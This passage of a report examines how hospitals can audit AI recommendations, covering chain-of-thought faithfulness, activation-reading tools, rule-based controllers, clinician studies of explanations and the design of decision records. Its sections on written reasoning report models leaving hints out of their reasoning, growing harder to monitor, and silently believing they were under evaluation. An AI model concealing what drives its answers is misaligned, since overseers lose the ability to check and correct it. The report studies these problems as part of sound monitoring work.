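The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better. A model could also score well overall but poorly on one hint. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, for example, scored 84.9% overall but only 16.7% on the hint about an earlier conversation.

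These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, a changed model and a looser definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. The rate for the professor hint was 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 97.3% with a keyword search backed by a panel of three models. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), concludes that faithfulness measured this way is not an objective property of a model. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a published rate and has to test its own model with cues from its own notes.

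Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for hint-related keywords, which appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though answers to multiple-choice questions may leave out the hint just because they are short. Either way, a hospital that saves only the final answer loses most of the acknowledgements of the hint.

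### What a missing mention proves

The conference version of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) objects that an explanation can omit a hint and still be faithful, because every explanation is incomplete. When models were given more room to write, the share of explanations that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. A hint can also affect the answer by changing the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions it. For example, the consultant's remark might lead the model to describe a borderline blood pressure as reassuring, and therefore to recommend waiting.

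This is a good reply to the claim that written reasoning is worthless, but it is less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the remark changed the recommendation. If the reasoning omits the remark, she cannot find out from the reasoning, regardless of whether the omission makes it unfaithful or only incomplete.

A model's reasoning can also stay much the same when its answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with matching answers. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed significantly more when its answer changed.

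The written reasoning of newer models may be even less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a similar decline in models the institute tested before release.

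Task difficulty also affects whether a model relies on its written reasoning, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether they carry through to what follows. If a model can assess a patient without writing anything down, its written reasoning may have no effect on the recommendation. This will probably be true of more tasks as models improve.

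### Translating internal activity into text

Some researchers examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text, instead of its written reasoning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a description must contain much of the activation's information if the activation can be rebuilt from it.

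Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not write this down, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. This confirmation was necessary because the training does not directly reward true descriptions, and a misleading one that produced a good reconstruction would score just as well.

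Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that discards noisy data and more reliably finds the intermediate facts a model uses in its reasoning. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

Lindsey writes that tools for translating internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An auditor should be at least as cautious. If a reading suggests that the model was representing the consultant's opinion at 02:00, she has good reason to test whether that opinion changed the recommendation, but the reading alone doesn't show that it did. A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually can't obtain such readings, because it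 has no access to the model's activations.

### Letting explicit rules decide

A hospital can avoid part of the problem by having the model extract the data and using a written rule to make the decision. The model might read the notes and extract a lactate of 4.0 from a sample taken at 02:10, and a rule might then call the team for any lactate of 4.0 or more that is less than six hours old. The rule trace records the exact condition that led to the call. It cannot show whether the model extracted the right number, but a reviewer can check the number against the notes, which is much easier than checking a judgment.

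*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tested a design of this kind on 600 questions about organisational policies. A small language model, Gemma4, retrieved the relevant policy and proposed a decision, such as "not allowed" or "needs review". In one version, the software checked the citations and saved an audit record but did not change the decision. In the other, a rule-based controller could also replace the decision.

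The controller changed 401 of the 600 decisions. It corrected 181, made 137 correct decisions wrong, and replaced 83 wrong decisions with different wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 61.2%, but the effect varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Model decides | Rules can override | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting conflicts between policies | 40.7% | 100.0% | +59.3 |
| Checking compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% | +2.0 |
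| Answering policy questions | 40.7% | 32.0% | −8.7 |
| Classifying risk | 70.7% | 47.3% | −23.3 |

The correct decision for all 150 conflict cases was "needs review", so a rule that sent every conflict to a person was certain to get a perfect score. On the remaining cases, the controller lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. The changes on compliance and policy questions were small enough to be due to chance, but the drop on risk classification was too large for that.

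Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that rules should decide only where the policy is precise, as with an explicit prohibition or missing mandatory evidence. Their results support this, but the benchmark's policies were short and mostly invented, one expert chose the correct answers, and the researchers had used errors on the same 600 questions to develop the system. In the hospital, a rule is suitable for handling an old lactate sample but not a nurse's note that the patient "isn't himself tonight."

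Both versions saved every field that the researchers considered necessary for reconstructing a decision, while ordinary document-retrieval systems saved about 81% of them. The version without the controller was therefore just as auditable. A hospital can keep a complete record without rules, although rules make the deciding condition exact.

### A sleep-support agent that logged its reasons

Rezaee and Boccagno built a small system that combines both approaches (*An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support*, 2026). An AI agent reviews 30 days of data on a person's sleep, activity and phone use, and decides whether to add, change, keep or remove reminders on their phone. Home automation software then sends the reminders according to fixed rules the agent wrote.

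The agent ran eight times between 14 and 20 August 2026. In the first three logs, it described the patterns as unclear or the data as insufficient. On 16 August it recorded that days with fewer steps had repeatedly coincided with shorter sleep, and it added an afternoon reminder to walk. In the last four runs it kept the reminder, noting that too little time had passed to judge it. Each log listed the data reviewed, any gaps, the pattern considered, the decision and any errors. Because the agent also logged the runs in which it changed nothing, a reviewer could tell a decision to do nothing from a crash.

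The automation rule shows exactly why a reminder appears on a given afternoon, but the only evidence for why the rule exists is the agent's own statement. Nobody tested whether the step counts led to the reminder, which an engineer could do by shuffling them among the days and running the agent again. The first author was the only user and also checked the logs. The trial shows that an agent can keep readable records, but not that its decisions were good or its stated reasons true.

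### Checking a stated reason

An auditor can use a model's stated reason as a lead, but should not accept it as a finding until she has changed the inputs and run the model again. She should give more weight to a reason's presence in the explanation than to its absence, because explanations often omit cues that changed the model's answer.

Suppose that at 02:00 the model recommended waiting, giving stable blood pressure as its reason, and the patient's heart stopped at 02:40. The notes also contained the consultant's remark that the patient was stable. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor runs each version of the prompt 20 times.

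| Version of the 02:00 prompt | Runs that recommend waiting |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 of 20 |
| Without a sentence about the patient's supper | 18 of 20 |
| With a dangerously low blood pressure | 17 of 20 |
| Without the consultant's remark | 5 of 20 |

In this invented case, the recommendation depended mostly on the remark and hardly at all on the stated reason. Deleting the supper sentence is a control, to check that removing a sentence does not by itself change the recommendation.

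The auditor can also test the reasoning itself. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three properties. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and necessary if altering it changes the answer. To test necessity, the auditor could change "blood pressure stable" to "blood pressure falling" in the saved reasoning and let the model continue from there. To check for incompleteness, she could delete the consultant's remark from the prompt while keeping the reasoning fixed. If the recommendation changes, the remark was affecting it independently of the reasoning. Both tests require a model that accepts edited reasoning, which is straightforward with open-weight models but often impossible with hosted ones.

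Changing the inputs can reveal only the influences that someone thinks to test. It can also miss the influence of repeated information. If two notes both call the patient stable, deleting either one may change nothing, so the auditor also has to test deleting both. She also needs the model version that made the recommendation. If the company hosting that version has withdrawn it, she can test only its successor, which may respond differently to the consultant's remark.

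## Showing the variables to the person who must act

The usual argument for showing reasons is that a person who can see why a system intervened will accept its good interventions and reject its bad ones. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) apply this argument to medicine in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. They point out that even a validated system makes random errors, as well as systematic errors for patients who differ from those in its training data. A doctor who sees which inputs drove a prediction can check it for signs of both kinds of error. In the running example, a nurse who knew that the lactate sample was bad could cancel the 03:00 call.

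To test this claim, researchers have to give people both correct and incorrect advice. If explanations simply make people more likely to agree, they will look helpful in any study where the advice is always correct. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, and its authors acknowledge that incorrect advice could impair people's performance.

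### Experiments with clinicians

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave both kinds of advice to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two cases alone, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the X-ray areas the model had relied on.

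| Help from the model | Accuracy compared with 73.0% unaided |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 points |
| Standard predictions and heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions and heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have had no effect. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The evidence of the fault was on the screen, but a clinician had to notice that the bright areas were bone and work out what this meant about the model.

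*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each doctor worked through 16 cases, some with no help, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI recommendation, and some with an AI recommendation and the importance of each input to it. The recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour on its own and by 85 when shown with the importance of each input. Nobody has established the right dose for such patients, so the experiment measured how much the advice changed the doctors' choices, not whether it improved them.

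The doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice, which suggests that a hospital can't evaluate a display just by asking staff whether they find it useful. But *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), a much smaller study, found that clinicians who called explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved with them. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Seeing AI predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3, a further drop small enough to be due to chance. Some clinicians did worse with explanations, and nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit.

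Reviews disagree about how much explanations help clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the further gain from heatmaps was not significant. The reviewers rated only eight of their studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* is more favourable, reporting that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, though not in every study. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance on a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations. But Nicolson and colleagues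 cite a study of antidepressant selection in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' choices worse.

### More agreement, with right and wrong advice alike

A recent experiment outside medicine shows how explanations can raise accuracy without helping people spot mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. The language model GPT-5.1 gave correct advice on 75% of the listings. Half the participants also saw the model's reasons.

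| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected incorrect advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Accuracy rose by 2.9 points overall because it rose by 4.7 points on three quarters of the listings and fell by 2.3 points on only one quarter. The fall could be due to chance, but there was no sign that reasons helped people reject bad advice.

Many hospital alerts are wrong far more often than this. Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, cite a test of a widely used sepsis model in which only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. If reasons changed nurses' responses to such an alert by the same amounts, the share of alerts they handled correctly would fall by about 1.5 points, because the 2.3-point loss would apply to the 88% of alerts that were false. This is only an illustration, since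 nurses who know an alert is usually wrong will reject it more often to begin with. A hospital might also accept several needless calls to avoid missing one deteriorating patient, but it should then lower the threshold openly instead of using persuasive explanations to get more calls answered.

Mishra and colleagues also tested a display that gave separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. It raised acceptance of correct advice but cut rejection of incorrect advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. People followed the advice more when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen listings for which agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the verdicts disagreed, the display did not change people's decisions. A screen that lists several abnormal vital signs could persuade people in the same way, even if the signs all have a single cause,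 such as the patient having just climbed back into bed.

Fluent explanations from language models carry the same risk. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only predictions relied more on accurate ones than on inaccurate ones. Adding explanations raised reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones, without meaningfully improving average accuracy. A meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite likewise found that AI assistance improved performance but explanations did not improve it further.

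### When reasons help people catch errors

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of getting the answer right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the advice without checking it. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance, which is agreement with incorrect advice, when they make checking much easier.

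They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time, and some participants also saw its route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. In a first experiment with 340 people, highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. In the largest mazes (50 by 50), highlighting reduced overreliance and raised accuracy, because following a highlighted line takes much less effort than solving the maze.

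The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers wrote out the same route in words ("left, up, right"), overreliance was no lower than with no explanation. When they coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, 114 people relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

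This explains Jabbour and colleagues' result fairly well. Anyone who sees a route go through a wall knows the answer is wrong. A heatmap over bone suggests the model is unreliable, but the clinician still has to read the X-ray to find out whether the patient has pneumonia. But the maze experiments were more favourable than most real settings, because every error was visible in the explanation. In a hospital, a wrong alert can come with an accurate list of abnormal values.

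Whether a reason is useful depends on whether the person who must act can check it on the spot. A nurse can take a pulse or repeat a blood pressure reading in about a minute. A lactate result is harder to check because it requires a new blood sample, but she can quickly see when the old one was taken and ask whether anything went wrong with it. She cannot check a statement that the patient "resembles earlier patients who deteriorated".

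The same applies in a cockpit. If the pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had been shown the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors side by side, they could have seen that at least one was wrong. A message that the angle of attack was high would not have let them make that comparison.

People can also reject bad advice because they know the subject. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians imperfect advice on six difficult cases. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, although following every recommendation would have done so in only 31.8%. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose it in 42.9%. The researchers think weak recommendations prompted the physicians to reconsider their own assessments.

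Such reconsideration takes time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links overreliance to time pressure and to highly reassuring explanations in a few studies. Some designers make people pause before they can see or accept advice, but Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment this reduced reliance on both correct and incorrect advice. A forced pause also makes little sense for an emergency call. Automatic braking stops the car before the driver could read a reason, so the reason is useful only afterwards.

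### Too many alerts

A reason that is easy to check doesn't help if the nurse dismisses the alert without reading it. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after receiving many of them, particularly uninformative ones. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examines this tendency in three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records included more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

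Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. A clinician who received two more per visit than a colleague would accept about half as large a share (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and clinicians did not gradually stop responding to newly introduced reminders. These are associations across clinicians, so they do not prove that removing a reminder would raise acceptance of the rest, but they suggest removing repeats first.

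The hospital's hourly alert could easily repeat. At 04:00 the software would recalculate the score from the same lactate sample and, if the other values had not changed, call the team again. It would be better to keep the first call open on the screen and send another only if a new result raises the score or nobody has responded.

Explanations also take up attention. Ancker and colleagues counted alerts, not the lines of text in them, but a nurse who has to read six reasons for every call will probably soon stop reading any of them. A hospital with too many false calls should therefore fix the threshold before it adds explanations.

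### Who should see the reasons

Amann and colleagues want explanations to be a normal part of clinical decision support. They argue that omitting explanations threatens core ethical values in medicine, and that good performance alone is enough only where explanation is impossible. They base part of their case on consent, since a patient who agrees to a treatment should understand in general terms how the software behind the recommendation works, and a doctor cannot explain an opaque system. The experiments on reliance do not weaken the consent argument, because it does not depend on explanations helping anyone catch errors.

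Many clinicians want reasons too. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, most of them from intensive care and emergency departments. Forty-five said that understanding an AI system's output increased their trust in it, and 45 said that overreliance on AI put patients at risk. The hospital should worry about this combination, because the experiments above show that an explanation can increase trust in a bad recommendation.

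Others hold that validation matters more than explanation. Nicolson and colleagues quote a recent argument that rigorous testing, on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, is "a more direct means" of achieving what people want from explanations. Doctors already accept laboratory tests on this basis. Amann and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor may know how a test works in general but cannot explain an individual result. On this view, detailed reasons belong mainly in the record, where reviewers have the time and expertise to use them.

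Interviews with 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia give this position some support. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed them deterioration alerts for which two explanation methods gave different reasons. The differences mostly didn't bother the clinicians as long as the alert was right, and they said they would assess the patient anyway. They valued explanations most for junior staff, complex cases and unfamiliar tools. Every alert in the exercise was correct, though, so the interviews do not show how the clinicians would have handled a false one.

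Those who favour validation have the better argument about faults in the model. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study failed to detect a bias that the hospital could have found by testing the model separately on patients over 80. But validation cannot reveal that tonight's blood sample went wrong, which a nurse may well know. It therefore makes sense to show everyone the input values behind an alert, which they can check, and to keep attributions and other details of the model's behaviour in the record. A nurse should be able to open these details but should not have to read them before acting.

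### A screen for the 03:00 call

The clinicians in Rahman and colleagues' interviews asked for much the same thing. Ten of the 14 wanted information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs instead of single readings. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. For the patient in the running example, the screen might look like this, with invented trends and test results:

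| On the screen | At 03:00 |
|---|---|
| Action | Call the rapid response team |
| Score | 48 (the alert calls above 35) |
| Deciding value | Lactate 4.0, up from 2.1 at 20:15 |
| Age of that value | Sample taken at 02:10, 50 minutes ago |
| Also raising the score | Heart rate 100 and systolic pressure 104, both at 02:58 |
| Missing inputs | None |
| What would cancel the call | A lactate of 2.7 or lower, if nothing else changes |
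| Reliability | In testing, 3 in 10 calls were for patients who were deteriorating |

Lactate has its own line because it is the only value that could cancel the call by itself. The nurse can see from the limit of 2.7 how wrong the result would have to be to cancel the call. A corrected result of 3.6 would not change the decision. She can call the team first and send a new sample while they are coming.

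The reliability line shows the nurse the validation result at the bedside. Most calls are false alarms, but three in ten are not, which is a good reason to look at the patient. The screen does not name a diagnosis because, as Azamfirei and colleagues note, lactate also depends on how well the liver clears it and on the body's stress response. For a patient with liver disease, a note of that history would help the nurse more than a precise attribution. Nine of the clinicians in Rahman and colleagues' study asked for such context.

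When a model has dozens of inputs, the software should test changes to them, singly and in pairs, and show only the few changes that could cancel the alert. If a language model made the recommendation, the screen should show the relevant notes, with their times and authors, before any argument the model wrote. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more tended to rely on the AI less, while those who used the AI's explanations more tended to rely on it more. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at the evidence.

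A missing input can be most dangerous when there is no alert. If nobody had measured this patient's lactate, the software might have added no points for it and scored the patient 18, well below the threshold. No alert screen would then appear to show the gap, so the ward's patient list should mark the score as incomplete and state that a lactate above 2.7 would trigger a call. A nurse or doctor can then decide whether to order the test.

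## What the decision record contains and how it is protected

The values on the 03:00 screen soon go out of date, so the hospital has to save them when the software makes the decision, and protect the record from later changes.

### A complete record of the 03:00 call

For the patient in the running example, the record might look like this, with invented version numbers and some invented times.

| Field | Entry |
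|---|---|
| Decision point | Patient code 4471, due at 03:00:00, calculated at 03:00:02 |
| Heart rate | 100, measured at 02:58 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 104, measured at 02:58 |
| Lactate | 4.0, sample taken at 02:10, result received at 02:41 |
| Missing inputs | None |
| Policy | Points rule, version 3.2, threshold 35, approved by the resuscitation committee |
| Score | 48 (lactate 30, heart rate 10, blood pressure 8) |
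| Deciding variable | Lactate (2.7 or lower would have cancelled the call) |
| Decision | Call the rapid response team |
| Alternatives | Wait (rejected because the score was above 35) |
| Propensity | 1 |
| Display | Exact text of the screen, layout version 5, opened at 03:00:40 |
| Human response | Nurse accepted the call at 03:01, team arrived at 03:08 |
| Outcome | Link to the patient's later records, for review after 24 hours |

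The record needs to show both when the lactate sample was taken and when the result arrived. If the result had arrived at 03:05 instead of 02:41, the software would have used the earlier value of 2.1, scored the patient 29 and made no call. A reviewer who knew only that the sample was taken at 02:10 might then conclude that the software had ignored a lactate of 4.0.

When better information arrives, the software should add it in a new entry that refers to the original and leave the original input unchanged. If the laboratory later corrects the lactate to 2.4, the score becomes 32, and overwriting the old value would make the call look like a mistake even though the rule required it on the information available at 03:00. The software can add the nurse's response and the patient's outcome in the same way, since they also arrive after the decision. An input that nobody measured should appear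 as "not measured", because a reviewer could mistake a blank for a failed transfer, or a default value for a real one.

The points rule's only alternative to calling is waiting. A system that chooses among several actions should list each action it rejected and the reason. The propensity is 1 because the rule always calls when the score is above 35. The propensity matters more for policies that choose partly at random, where analysts need it to estimate how a different policy would have performed.

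The display field holds the words shown on the screen because a later version of the software might lay out the same data differently. The response field should show whether the nurse accepted the call or never answered, and give the reason for any override.

### Decision points without an intervention

At 02:00, an hour earlier, the same patient had a heart rate of 96, a blood pressure of 110 and a lactate of 2.1 from the 20:15 sample. These score 8, 5 and 11 points, for a total of 24, so the software made no call. The record of that decision should have the same fields. A reviewer could see from it that the lactate result was 5 hours and 45 minutes old, and might ask whether an earlier test would have brought the team sooner.

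A hospital also needs these records of cases without a call to find out how many deteriorating patients the alert misses. Suppose a ward has ten calls in a month, three of them for patients who were deteriorating. The hospital can calculate from the call records alone that three in ten calls were justified. If the other records show that five more patients deteriorated without a call, the alert caught only three of eight. A hospital that logs only calls cannot calculate the second figure, so it could easily overrate an alert that rarely goes off.

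If the software records every calculation, a missing entry means that it did not run or could not save its result. If it records only calls, a night when the server was down looks the same as a night when no call was needed.

### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues propose five dimensions, each with two measures, for judging whether an agent's record is adequate. Most apply equally well to an alert.

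| Dimension | What a reviewer has to establish | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the required fields available for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | Share of phases in the record, such as retries and approvals; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a rule | Share of rules that a reviewer can check from the record; delay between a violation and its discovery |
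| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the recoverable chain |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the evidence is trustworthy | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify the record |

A log can do well on one measure and badly on the measure paired with it. If the hospital's log contained only the time of each calculation, it would include every action but almost nothing a reviewer could use. Similarly, a log that covers nine of ten phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

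Missing phases can also lead a reviewer to blame the wrong people. Suppose the first message to the team's pagers failed and the software tried again five minutes later. If the record omits the failed attempt, the team looks slow. It is just as easy to lose track of who was responsible, for example if a nurse cancels a call using a login that the whole ward shares.

The third dimension covers rules that a computer can check, such as the hospital's six-hour limit on the age of a lactate sample. For each rule there are three possible results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record does not settle the matter. Nian and colleagues write the last as ⊥ and prove a proposition about it. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to check rule $\pi$, let $S_\pi$ be the steps that could supply them, and let $\widehat F(s;\mathcal L)$ be the fields about step $s$ that a reviewer can recover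 from record $\mathcal L$. Then for any required field $f\in F_\pi$,

$$f\notin\bigcup_{s\in S_\pi}\widehat F(s;\mathcal L)\;\Longrightarrow\;\pi(\mathcal L)=\bot$$

If a field that a rule requires is missing from every relevant step, nobody can check that rule from the record. Suppose one patient's day should produce 24 hourly entries with ten required fields each. The software saves 23 entries, so the share of actions in the record is 0.96. Each saved entry has nine of the ten fields, so the share of fields is 0.90. But the missing field is always the time of the lactate sample, so nobody can check the six-hour rule, or any other rule about the sample's age, for any call that day. Saving more entries without that field would not help.

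Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not a deep result". Their proof assumes that a reviewer always needs every required field, which isn't quite true of rules with several conditions. If a hospital allows calls only when the lactate is recent and the patient has not declined emergency treatment, a record that the patient had declined is enough to show that a call broke the rule, whatever the sample's age. A reviewer might also find the sample time in the laboratory's database, if it is still there. The practical advice is still sound. Before the software goes live, the hospital should list the rules it will want to check and work out which fields each one needs.

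A system counts as auditable in this framework when it reaches a minimum on seven of the ten measures. Each organisation sets its own minimums, and Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on choosing them.

### A decision record designed for hospitals

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed record for hospital administration. In its system, a language model proposes a step, such as sending a referral, and separate software checks the proposal against the hospital's rules. The software then approves the step, returns it for revision, or blocks it and passes it to a person.

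In the paper's example, a patient is ready to move to a nursing facility. The language model proposed sending the referral at 14:02, but a mandatory screening form was missing, so the software returned the proposal and drafted a task for staff to obtain the form. The record shows which rule failed, the rule's version, and the reason (a missing document). It also shows that a second rule, about the patient's medication list, passed. It lists two facilities that were rejected, one because it had not confirmed that it could provide the necessary care and the other because it was outside the patient's insurance network.

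ClinGuard adds some fields that the hospital alert could usefully copy. One identifies the exact build of the software that checked the proposal, so that a reviewer does not test a later build by mistake. Another gives the version of the key that signed the entry. However, the fields Wu and colleagues list do not include a propensity or the text that staff saw on screen.

The example record also omits the patient's data. Instead, it has pointers to the data, including a query for the most recent creatinine result, and a hash, a short code calculated from the data. A year later, that query will return a different result. The hash can confirm whether a given set of values is the original, but nobody can recover the values from it. A hospital that uses this design must therefore also store a copy of the data.

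Wu and colleagues have tested ClinGuard only on past and synthetic patient data. None of the transactions in their load tests reached approval, partly because required forms were missing from the data, so the tests did not cover the record of a step the system carried out. Three of the researchers are named as inventors on a pending patent application for the method.

### Testing what an auditor can learn from a record

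In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) compared two kinds of record by asking which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone. The first record was a log from admission control, software that accepts or rejects each proposed change to a computer cluster. The second was a "decision artifact" from Chernov's own prototype, which chooses among several options and records all of them. The test used ten published rules, each with one compliant and one non-compliant example.

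| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it choose? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can the auditor derive the decision again? | Yes | No |

On average, an auditor could answer 6.0 of the six questions from the artifact and 2.0 from the log. But Chernov chose the questions, and three of the four that an auditor could not answer from the log are about choosing between options. Admission control only ever receives one proposal, so its log could not have contained answers to those three.

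Chernov considers the last question the strongest because it involves no judgement by the author. An auditor could rederive all ten decisions from their artifacts by picking the highest-ranked option that had passed the rules. This confirms that each choice followed from the recorded rankings and rule results, but not that those were right. If the software had wrongly passed an option, the auditor would derive the same wrong decision. For the 03:00 call, the equivalent check would be to confirm that 48 is more than 35. A full replay, running the recorded inputs through the recorded policy version, would also reveal an error in the 48.

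The prototype's record was incomplete by Chernov's own definition, which has seven parts. It fully recorded three, partly recorded three more, and omitted the snapshot of conditions at the time of the decision. It still scored six out of six because none of the questions covered the information available to the system when it made the decision, which a family in a hospital would probably ask about first.

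### How records fail in a running system

A well-designed record can still go wrong when software fills it in every day. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes such problems in Oralytics, a trial of phone prompts to encourage toothbrushing. Twice a day, an algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt. It updated its policy every week, using data from the participants' electric toothbrushes and phones.

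The term "algorithm fidelity" covers two responsibilities of an algorithm in a trial, which are to protect the participants and to preserve the scientific value of the data. To preserve that value, the software in one trial saved the inputs, the action and its probability, the result, the random seeds, and every version of the code. It saved the probabilities directly because analysts might not be able to recalculate them if, for example, an operating system update forced the engineers to change the code halfway through the trial.

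Automatic checks sorted problems into three grades. Red problems, such as far too many prompts or a failure to save data, endangered participants or data. Yellow problems stopped the algorithm from learning or personalising. Both grades triggered an immediate email to the engineers. Green problems needed only careful documentation, so that analysts could allow for them later.

One yellow problem appeared as more participants joined the trial. The algorithm's software exceeded a limit on requests per minute and received empty responses, so it could not assemble the inputs for a participant's decision. A check detected the unreadable data and emailed the engineers, who reorganised the requests.

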